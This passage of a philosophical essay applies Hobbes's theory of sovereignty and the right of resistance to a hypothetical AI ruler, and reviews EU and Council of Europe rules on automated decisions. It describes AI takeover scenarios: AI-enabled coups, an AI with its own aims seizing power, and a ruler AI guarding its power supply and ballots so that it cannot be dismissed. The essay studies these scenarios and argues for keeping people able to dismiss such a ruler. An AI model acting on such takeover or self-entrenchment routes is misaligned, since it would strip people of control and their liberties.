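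But fair treatment might not depend on fear. *Artificial Persons* argues that artificial persons could cooperate on fair terms because they have what John Rawls called the two moral powers, a sense of justice and the ability to form a conception of the good. If that is right, an AI ruler might treat weak people fairly simply because doing so is fair. Hobbes would think it unwise to count on this, because he doubts that most people keep their promises when they have nothing to fear. People also know much less about a machine's motives than about one another's.

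### Ruling without a covenant

In chapter 31, Hobbes discusses God as a ruler whom nobody can resist. He argues that by nature everyone had a right to rule everyone else. People gave up this right and set up sovereigns because none of them was strong enough to enforce it. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled the others as he pleased. Hobbes concludes that to anyone with such power "the dominion of all men adhereth naturally".

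If an AI ruler had power like this, it wouldn't need anybody's consent, and it would do no injustice however it treated people. But people would have promised it nothing, so they would keep the whole right of nature, which is much broader than the true liberties of subjects. Someone who blew up one of the ruler's power lines would do no injustice, just as a captive does none by breaking his chains.

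In chapter 15 of *De Cive*, however, Hobbes says that a weaker person who despairs of resisting a stronger one has a natural obligation to yield, and he explains our obligation to obey God this way. By this reasoning, people might have a duty to obey an AI ruler simply because they were helpless, but the duty would last only as long as they despaired of resisting. An engineer who found a flaw in the ruler's defences would no longer be certain of losing, and she would break no promise by using it.

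No machine is omnipotent. Even an overwhelmingly strong AI ruler might prefer not to fight everybody, so it might offer people their lives and bodily freedom in return for obedience, as Hobbes's conquerors do. In chapter 14, Hobbes says that nobody can make a covenant with an animal, because animals don't understand speech and can't accept a transfer of rights. An AI that understood and accepted such a transfer would pass this test, though Hobbes always describes the sovereign as a man or an assembly.

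If we extended Hobbes's theory to machines, an AI ruler that seized power by force could acquire a sovereign's rights by frightening people into submission. Many readers will find this a good reason to reject Hobbes's view of consent, but the objection applies just as much to human conquerors. People who covenanted to obey out of fear would still keep the true liberties of subjects.

### What forces the army to obey

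Hobbes understood how much rulers depend on those who serve them. In *Behemoth*, one speaker asks what can make people obey the laws if they don't know their duty. He says an army might, then asks, "But what shall force the army?" He mentions the janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's own troops, who had killed Sultan Osman in his palace. Elsewhere in the book, Hobbes says that the power of the mighty has no foundation "but in the opinion and belief of the people".

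In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues for monarchy on the grounds that a ruler depends on his subjects. A king can't be rich or secure if his people are poor, or too weak to fight his enemies. Nobody can call him to account for harming his subjects, but he usually harms himself by doing so.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a similar argument about modern states in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and ask what would happen if states stopped depending on their people. They think states serve people partly because of elections, but perhaps even more because states need people to work, pay taxes and fight. They give the example of a state that lives on oil revenue and so needs its people less. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less reason to listen to everyone else.

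On their account, a state's armed forces restrain it in two ways. A government can't do too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from, since the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services. Replacing soldiers and police with machines could remove both restraints, and better surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began. If AI companies also paid most of the taxes, the government would lose little by taking away people's rights.

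This could happen without anyone plotting it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to replace officials and soldiers because rival states are doing so and because machines work faster and cost less. AI systems are also attractive because, if their makers can control them, they don't take bribes or defy orders out of conviction. Hobbes would have seen the appeal, since he blamed the English civil war largely on people who acted on their own opinions. But replacing people with such machines would also remove the protection he relied on in chapter 19, because a king with machine farmers and soldiers could be rich and secure while his people starved.

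*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, describes a faster route to the same result. They argue that a small group could use AI to seize power, because machines could do the work of the many people whose cooperation is normally needed. If a general took power this way, Peter and the other conscripts couldn't weaken him by staying at home, as they could a king who needed them.

A commenter on LessWrong objects that such a plot might not leave its human leader in charge. He would have to trust the AIs to seize power for him, and he couldn't easily use people to control them at the same time. An AI with aims of its own might then take power. If so, an AI could fairly quickly come to rule Hammond's AI-strengthened state, and Hobbes's question about what forces the army would then apply to the machines.

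An AI ruler might also depend on its enforcers. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that when one AI delegates tasks to other AIs, they may have reasons to subvert or overpower it, much as ministers have overthrown kings. But this would help people only if the enforcers cared about them. Sultan Osman's subjects, for example, were not necessarily better off after the janissaries overthrew him.

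### Whether people would let it happen

The best of the newer replies is *Why do we need social singularity?* by the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026). He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. The paper's feedback loops all make the danger worse, whereas in history people have also noticed what a technology was doing to them and fought over it. He compares the expectation that AI will soon take over to a bank run, in which customers who expect a collapse can cause one. That expectation might likewise cause a political upheaval before any AI is able to.

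Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, replying that people may find it hard to coordinate because losses in one area weaken them in others. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence the governments that might have protected those workers. But Jedlička is right that this doesn't rule out a fight. *Behemoth* supports his point, since it describes a king who lost his power when opinion turned against him.

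But Jedlička's objection is much stronger before machines take over enforcement than after. A change of opinion can bring a government down while its soldiers are still human, but once machines replace them, people may be just as angry and have far less effect. Jedlička has shown that the handover may never happen, or may happen only in some countries, but he hasn't shown that people could reverse it.

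Fear of AI could also push people towards a strong ruler. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) observes that if the pessimistic accounts, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, are right, radical action might be necessary to prevent a catastrophe. Frightened people might want a government powerful enough to take such action, and Hobbes thought that fear was what led people to set up a sovereign.

### What the right would be worth

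If the handover did happen, one could reasonably say that the right to resist would make no practical difference. The right puts no duty on the ruler, so its value depends on what the resister can do. The forty mutineers in their fort could kill some of the king's soldiers and perhaps get a pardon in exchange for surrendering. A ruler that could replace every machine it lost would have no need to bargain with them.

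Staying silent would be no safer. Hammond imagines lie detectors that are 99.999 per cent reliable and can work from a secret recording of someone's face. The merchant would still have no duty to confess, but a ruler with such a device could find out whether she had smuggled wine even if she said nothing.

When Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, a condemned man led to the gallows by armed guards had little more hope of escape than someone surrounded by drones would. Hobbes still held that such a man had the right to resist, so he can't have thought the right depended on a good chance of success. The right would give people little protection against an overwhelmingly powerful AI ruler, but it already gave little to most condemned men.

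The right still determines what people have promised and who has done wrong. Suppose an AI ruler has ended crime and famine, and almost everyone has accepted it. It condemns Anna to death for keeping her musket, and she hides in the hills. Her neighbours say she should come down, since she has lived safely under this ruler for years. On Hobbes's argument, they are mistaken, because even if she agreed to obey the ruler, she never agreed to let it kill her without a struggle. She therefore does no injustice by hiding, even if the ruler's machines find her the next morning.

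A subject keeps the right to resist being killed, however she consented to be ruled. Chung and Schiff, in *AI and the Social Contract*, judge AI governance by explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent, and Hobbes accepts at least the first two. He says in the Review and Conclusion of *Leviathan* that someone who lives openly under a conqueror's protection has submitted to him. Using an AI ruler's courts and hospitals might therefore count as accepting its rule, but it wouldn't count as a promise to let the ruler kill her.

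However, the right means only that Anna does no wrong by resisting. The ruler still does her no injustice, whether or not she covenanted to obey it. The ruler would answer only to God, and that wouldn't worry a machine as it might worry a king. Anyone who wants to say that the AI ruler wronged Anna has to give her a claim-right, which Hobbes doesn't.

The right would matter more in practice if the ruler still needed people to carry out its orders. Suppose a technician has to approve every drone sent after Anna. If he believes that he may refuse a dishonourable order without injustice, he is more likely to refuse it, and if most technicians believe this, the ruler will struggle to get such orders carried out. *Behemoth* holds that a ruler's power depends on people's opinions, and here those opinions would include what the technicians believe about their liberties.

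But Hobbes gives the technician less freedom than this suggests. The liberties protect the person who refuses, not the victim. A technician who merely thinks Anna's sentence is unfair has less excuse than a son ordered to execute his father, and less still if he has enlisted. Kulveit and colleagues think refusals have restrained governments, but Hobbes would call many of those refusals unjust. They protected people because soldiers and officials were able to disobey, whether or not they had a right to.

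I think the right would therefore keep its meaning under an AI ruler but gradually lose most of its practical value as machines took over more jobs. A ruler that had automated its police but still needed people to repair its power stations would have to take some account of what those people would tolerate.

If Sreedhar is correct that people transfer only the rights their covenant requires, the subjects of an AI ruler might keep more of their natural liberty than Hobbes's subjects do, though they would be less able to defend it. A king needs his subjects to pay for his wars, help him punish criminals, and fight in an emergency. An AI ruler with its own machines might need none of this, so people would have much less reason to promise it. They would still have to stop fighting one another and accept a common judge.

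## Which liberties people should keep when AI is given authority to govern

People who agreed to be ruled by an AI could decide beforehand which rights to give up. Suppose two parties in a small country have fought a civil war and neither trusts the other to govern, so the citizens covenant with one another to accept an AI system's decisions as final. Like Hobbes's subjects, they want peace and safety and don't want to give up more than they have to.

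I test each liberty below against Sreedhar's three principles of reasonable expectations, fidelity and necessity. She wrote about human sovereigns, so the results for AI are mine, as are the table's verdicts on the narrow, broad and agency views.

| What a person may do | Sreedhar's principles | Narrow view | Broad view | Agency view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help in her own death | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
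| Refuse to help in her own ruin | Given up if she can still live | Given up | Kept if she would lose her means of living | Kept if she judges that her safety requires it |
| Take what she needs to live | Kept, subject to rationing | Kept for food, air and medicine | Also covers moving from place to place | Kept, and she judges what she needs |
| Stay silent under accusation | Kept | Kept for her own crimes | Also covers close relatives | Kept, and she may destroy evidence to save herself |
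| Refuse dangerous service | Kept unless no machine or volunteer can do it | Kept except in an emergency, which the ruler declares | Also covers degrading work | Kept, and she judges the danger |
| Believe what she likes | Kept | Kept, but the ruler may investigate her beliefs | She may also refuse a scan or an implant | Kept, and the ruler may not manipulate her |
| End the arrangement | Depends on whether peace needs a permanent ruler | Given up | Given up, unless the ruler makes life unbearable | Kept |

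### Death and ruin

A subject may refuse to help with her own execution. Nobody could rely on her promise to help, and making that promise would defeat her purpose in joining the covenant. A ruler with its own machines also doesn't need her help.

AI, though, widens what counts as helping with one's own execution. Hobbes had in mind an order to kill oneself. Anna, whom the ruler has condemned for keeping her musket, might help without meaning to, by carrying a phone that reports her location. If she throws the phone into a river, she is refusing to assist in her own death. The liberty should cover that refusal, even if a law requires everyone to carry a phone.

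Orders that would ruin someone financially are different. Suppose the ruler decides that a boatbuilder's yard belongs to her cousin and orders her to hand over the keys, which will bankrupt her. Most people who lose a lawsuit obey when the court can enforce its decision, so the other citizens can expect her to obey too. She can still live without the yard. And a ruler that could never bankrupt anyone would settle few property disputes, though settling them is much of what people want a ruler for. All three principles therefore allow the transfer. A defender of the broad view could answer that Hobbes also protects a man's "means of living", but this would excuse the boatbuilder only if she had no other way to support herself.

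### Food that nobody can steal

Hobbes lets a subject disobey an order to go without food or medicine, and he excuses a starving man who takes bread. People under an AI ruler would have to let it ration a scarce medicine, since otherwise they would fight over it, but they wouldn't have to accept a food ration too small to live on.

But an AI ruler might never need to give such an order. If it ran the payment system and the warehouses, it could starve a man by closing his account. He would have no command to disobey, and he could hardly take food from an unstaffed warehouse with steel doors.

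He needs a claim-right to food, and Sreedhar's principles can't supply one, because they determine only what people have promised, not what anyone owes them. The citizens would have to write a duty to provide food into the grant of authority, and someone other than the ruler would have to be able to enforce it. On the broad view, they should add transport, since Hobbes lists ways to go from place to place among the things people need. A ruler that controlled every vehicle could confine someone to her village.

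### Guilt without a confession

Nobody expects a guilty merchant to keep a promise to confess to smuggling, and an AI ruler needs her confession even less than a king does. It could compare the fuel she buys with the voyages she declares, and photographs might show how low her boat sits in the water on the way home. As the ruler gets better at gathering such evidence, its case for demanding a confession weakens, but her silence also protects her less.

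The liberty not to accuse a father protects even less. A son can refuse to testify, but his phone may hold years of his father's messages. If the ruler has the son's DNA, it may be able to link his father to a drop of blood even if the son refuses to help.

Hobbes's rule about torture helps more here than his remarks on silence. What a tortured man says may guide a search but doesn't count as testimony, and people could limit a machine's inferences in the same way. If the ruler calculates that the merchant is probably a smuggler, it may search her cellar, and any untaxed wine it finds is evidence. If the cellar is empty, the ruler shouldn't convict her on the calculation alone, because it would have reached the same result for an honest merchant with the same fuel bills.

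The merchant can't answer an inference if she doesn't know what the ruler concluded or which records it used. Courts often convict on circumstantial evidence, and a good inference may be more reliable than an eyewitness, but in an ordinary court she can question the eyewitness and explain her fuel bills to the judge. To replace the protection silence used to give her, she needs a right to see the inference and dispute it, which is also a claim-right.

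### Dangerous service

Hobbes withdraws the liberty to avoid battle when the state needs everyone who can fight. A ruler with machines would seldom need everyone, so if only necessity justifies taking liberties away, people should give up much less. Suppose a power station floods, its robots fail, and someone has to close a valve by hand. If an engineer will do it for good pay, the ruler doesn't need to compel anyone. If nobody volunteers and the whole country would lose power, whoever the ruler orders to go probably has to obey.

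The ruler would judge whether a machine could do the job, and it might prefer to send Peter because he costs less to replace than a robot. The grant would therefore have to distinguish work that no machine can do from work that a person can do more cheaply. Hobbes didn't need this distinction, since his sovereign had only people to send.

The broad view would also let people refuse degrading work, such as approving the drones that hunt Anna. If machines did most other jobs, much of the work left for people might be approving and repairing the machines that use force, so the liberty to refuse such work could matter more than it did under a king.

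### Beliefs that a machine can read or change

Joan, the weaver who thinks it is a sin to kneel before images, was free to think so because no king could see her beliefs or change them by an order. An AI ruler might infer her beliefs from what she reads, and might change them by choosing what she reads for the next ten years.

Joan's promise to believe something is void because she can't keep it. But she could keep a promise to watch whatever the ruler shows her until she changes her mind, so the principle of reasonable expectations doesn't protect her from being held to that promise.

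Limiting the ruler to necessary restrictions protects the subject better, though Hobbes gives the ruler an argument for controlling what people teach. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan* he says that people's actions come from their opinions, so he lets the sovereign decide which doctrines may be taught. A king had to worry about opinions early because he might be too weak to stop a congregation once it took up arms. An AI ruler that could stop a riot within minutes could leave the congregation alone until it broke the law.

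The agency view gives the strongest reason to protect freedom of belief. People who may dismiss a ruler have to form an opinion of it, and a ruler that could control their opinions could prevent its own dismissal.

### What European law adds

Several of these liberties are worth little without a claim-right, and European law already gives people some claim-rights against automated decisions. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on her. The organisation that controls her data owes her the corresponding duty. It may automate the decision if she explicitly consents, if a contract with her makes this necessary, or if a law allows it and provides safeguards. In the first two cases, she can insist that a person review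 the decision.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, calls Article 22 a prohibition with limited exceptions and criticises a European Commission proposal to change this. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can't begin until its members agree theirs. For now, Article 22 applies unchanged.

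The EU's AI Act mostly places duties on the companies and public bodies that make or use AI systems. Some of the bans in Article 5, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, come close to the liberties discussed above:

- Nobody may use AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone. AI may support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime.
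- Nobody may use a person's biometric data, such as her face, to infer her political opinions or religious beliefs, though there is an exception for sorting biometric data in law enforcement.
- Nobody may use AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Nobody may use manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm.

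The first ban resembles the limit on inference that I drew from Hobbes, but it concerns the risk of committing an offence, so it may not cover a system that concludes the merchant has already smuggled wine. The second would protect Joan's face but not her reading list, and the third doesn't cover a lie detector in a police station. Article 5 is also worded as a duty on whoever sells or uses the system, not as a right of the person affected, who benefits if the authorities enforce it.

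Article 14 also protects people indirectly. It requires the makers of high-risk systems, including many used by police and employers, to design them so that people can oversee them, override their results and stop them. Article 86 creates a true claim-right. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision can demand an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in it, and the organisation that used the system must provide one.

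The bans above have applied since February 2025, but amendments in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products such as machinery. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) describes these as dates for Chapter III, which contains Article 14. Article 86 is in another chapter, so its date may not have moved, but it may have little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

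The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI that places its duties on states. Under the convention, each state must give people a way to complain and enough information to contest decisions that AI makes or substantially informs. Each state must also consider banning uses that it thinks are incompatible with human rights or democracy. Someone like the merchant would normally get her claim-right from the laws her own state passed to implement the convention.

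The convention is not yet in force. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* says it needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, but only the EU, which isn't a member of the Council, has ratified it.

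The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The convention excludes national defence and doesn't require states to apply it to AI that protects their national security. Hobbes made a similar exception to grants of liberty. Because of these exceptions, neither the AI Act nor the convention would help Peter refuse military service. The man whose account the ruler has closed might get an explanation and perhaps a human review, but the rules don't entitle him to bread.

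These rules also assume that people are in charge of the AI system. The AI Act defines a deployer as a person, public authority or other body that uses an AI system. If the system held final authority, the officials who owe these duties would answer to it, and it could repeal the law. The merchant's claim-rights would then last only as long as the system allowed, like the legal rights of Hobbes's subjects under their sovereign.

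### Whether people should be able to end the arrangement

The main disagreement is therefore about what happens if the ruler governs badly. People could keep only the other liberties in the table, which form a Hobbesian minimum, and leave the ruler unaccountable. Or they could grant authority only on the condition that they can end the arrangement, as in Hampton's agency contract.

The Hobbesian minimum would appeal to people who have just fought a civil war, because neither party could remove the judge. It also fits Martinich's argument against a right to rebel.

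Hobbes held that subjects owe a ruler obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them. A king who governs badly enough usually loses the power to protect his subjects eventually. An AI ruler with its own machines might govern badly for centuries and still be able to protect everyone, so the duty to obey it would never lapse. Kings also die, and the next one may be better. People who made a permanent grant of authority to an AI would be risking their safety on a system whose later conduct they couldn't foresee. On the principle of fidelity, this is a strong reason to doubt that they could make such a grant.

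The case against revocability is that a ruler can't settle disputes if any faction can switch it off. Suppose each party in the small country holds a key that turns the ruler off. The ruler awards a river to farmers who support one party, and the other party threatens to use its key. If the ruler gives in, the party that made the threat has decided who gets the water. If the ruler refuses and the party uses its key, the country has no ruler and the farmers will probably fight. *Hobbesian Political Authority and the Right of Resistance* points out that any right subjects keep seems to leave them some private judgment. A key leaves them far more, because the loser of any dispute can use it.

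This is a good objection to the keys, but it doesn't apply to every way of ending the arrangement. The citizens could elect an assembly that meets every five years and may dismiss the ruler by a two-thirds vote, but can't change individual decisions. Then the farmers who lost the river couldn't get it back by threatening to walk out.

Hobbes discusses similar arrangements. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, he says that a king whose power others can limit is only a minister of those who can limit it. In *De Cive*, he compares a people who choose a king for a limited time, and keep the right to meet again, to a sleeping monarch, who still has his power while his ministers use it.

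By this reasoning, the assembly would be the sovereign and the AI its minister. The state would still have a final judge, as Hobbes required, though he thought assemblies quarrelled more than kings did. The disagreement about revocability is therefore about whether to have an AI ruler at all, because an AI that people can dismiss doesn't hold final authority.

Regular votes would also ease the conflict Mansell sees between each subject's judgment and the sovereign's. An assembly could give one public judgment on whether the ruler still protects people, so subjects would have less reason to act on their own.

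I therefore think people should keep the power to end the AI's rule, provided that no single faction can use it. Peace may require a final judge, but that judge doesn't have to be a machine. But the citizens turned to an AI because they couldn't trust one another to govern. If they can run an assembly fairly, they have less need of an AI ruler. Otherwise, one party may take over the assembly and gain the power to dismiss the AI.

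The people, as the sleeping monarch, must also be able to take power back. A vote would be useless if the AI counted the ballots and guarded its own power supply. People would have to control both, and enough of them would have to know how to run the hospitals and courts as soon as the AI stopped governing. Five years is also too long to wait if the ruler starts killing people, so the citizens might let a panel of nine judges suspend it at once. But nine people are easier to bribe or frighten than a whole assembly, and a party that controlled five of them would regain its power over the AI.
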